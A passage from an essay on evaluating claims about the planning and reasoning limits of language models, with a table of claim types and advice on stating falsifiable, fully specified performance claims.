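Claims about limits age in different ways, depending on what they rest on.

| Kind of claim | Example | What happens as models change |
|---|---|---|
| Dated test result | o1-preview solved 23.6% of 110 long Blocksworld problems in 2024 | Stays true, but says less about current models |
| Claim about delivery | GPT-5.6 Sol fails most ARC-AGI-3 games in a harness that discards its reasoning | May stop mattering without a new model, once someone changes the harness |
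| Theorem with stated resource bounds | No transformer of fixed depth and polynomial size can find routes on every map with a very short chain of thought, if NL ⊄ TC⁰ | Stays true if the assumption does, but doesn't cover models with longer chains |
| Claim about a whole architecture | Models that predict one token at a time can't plan | A single clear counterexample refutes it |

Many of the disputes began when someone mistook one kind of claim for another. The claim that language models can't plan is about an architecture, but it was based on dated test results. Apple suggested there was a fundamental barrier to reasoning, based partly on puzzles that models failed because of how the test was set up. LeCun's formula looks like a theorem about an architecture, but its conclusion depends on an error rate that researchers have to measure for each model.

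Claims about what a model can guarantee tend to stay true longer than claims about its scores. A model that solves 99.9% of planning problems still needs a sound outside verifier to certify that its next plan is correct. Similarly, Corrêa and colleagues know of no purely generative method that guarantees the shortest plan, even though Gemini sometimes finds it.

A claim about performance should name the model, the scaffold, the reasoning budget and the change that would refute it. It should also give the model's version and, where possible, how its developers trained it. For the rest, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) offers a useful checklist. It treats the model, the prompt, the method of choosing tokens, any search or voting, the stopping rule, the evaluator and the budget as a single system. A score measures that whole system, so changing any part could change the score.

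On tasks with random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used all of its 65,536 reasoning tokens. Some of its failures may therefore be due to the token limit, and raising the limit would test this.

A more durable version of "language models can't plan" might start with the fact that GPT-4.1 solved 20 of 360 new planning tasks with default settings, no tools and two worked examples in the prompt. A critic could then predict that, before 2028, no model trained without reinforcement learning on checkable problems will solve half of such tasks in one attempt, using at most 65,536 output tokens. A single model that did so would refute the prediction, provided its developer disclosed enough about its training to show that it had no such reinforcement learning.
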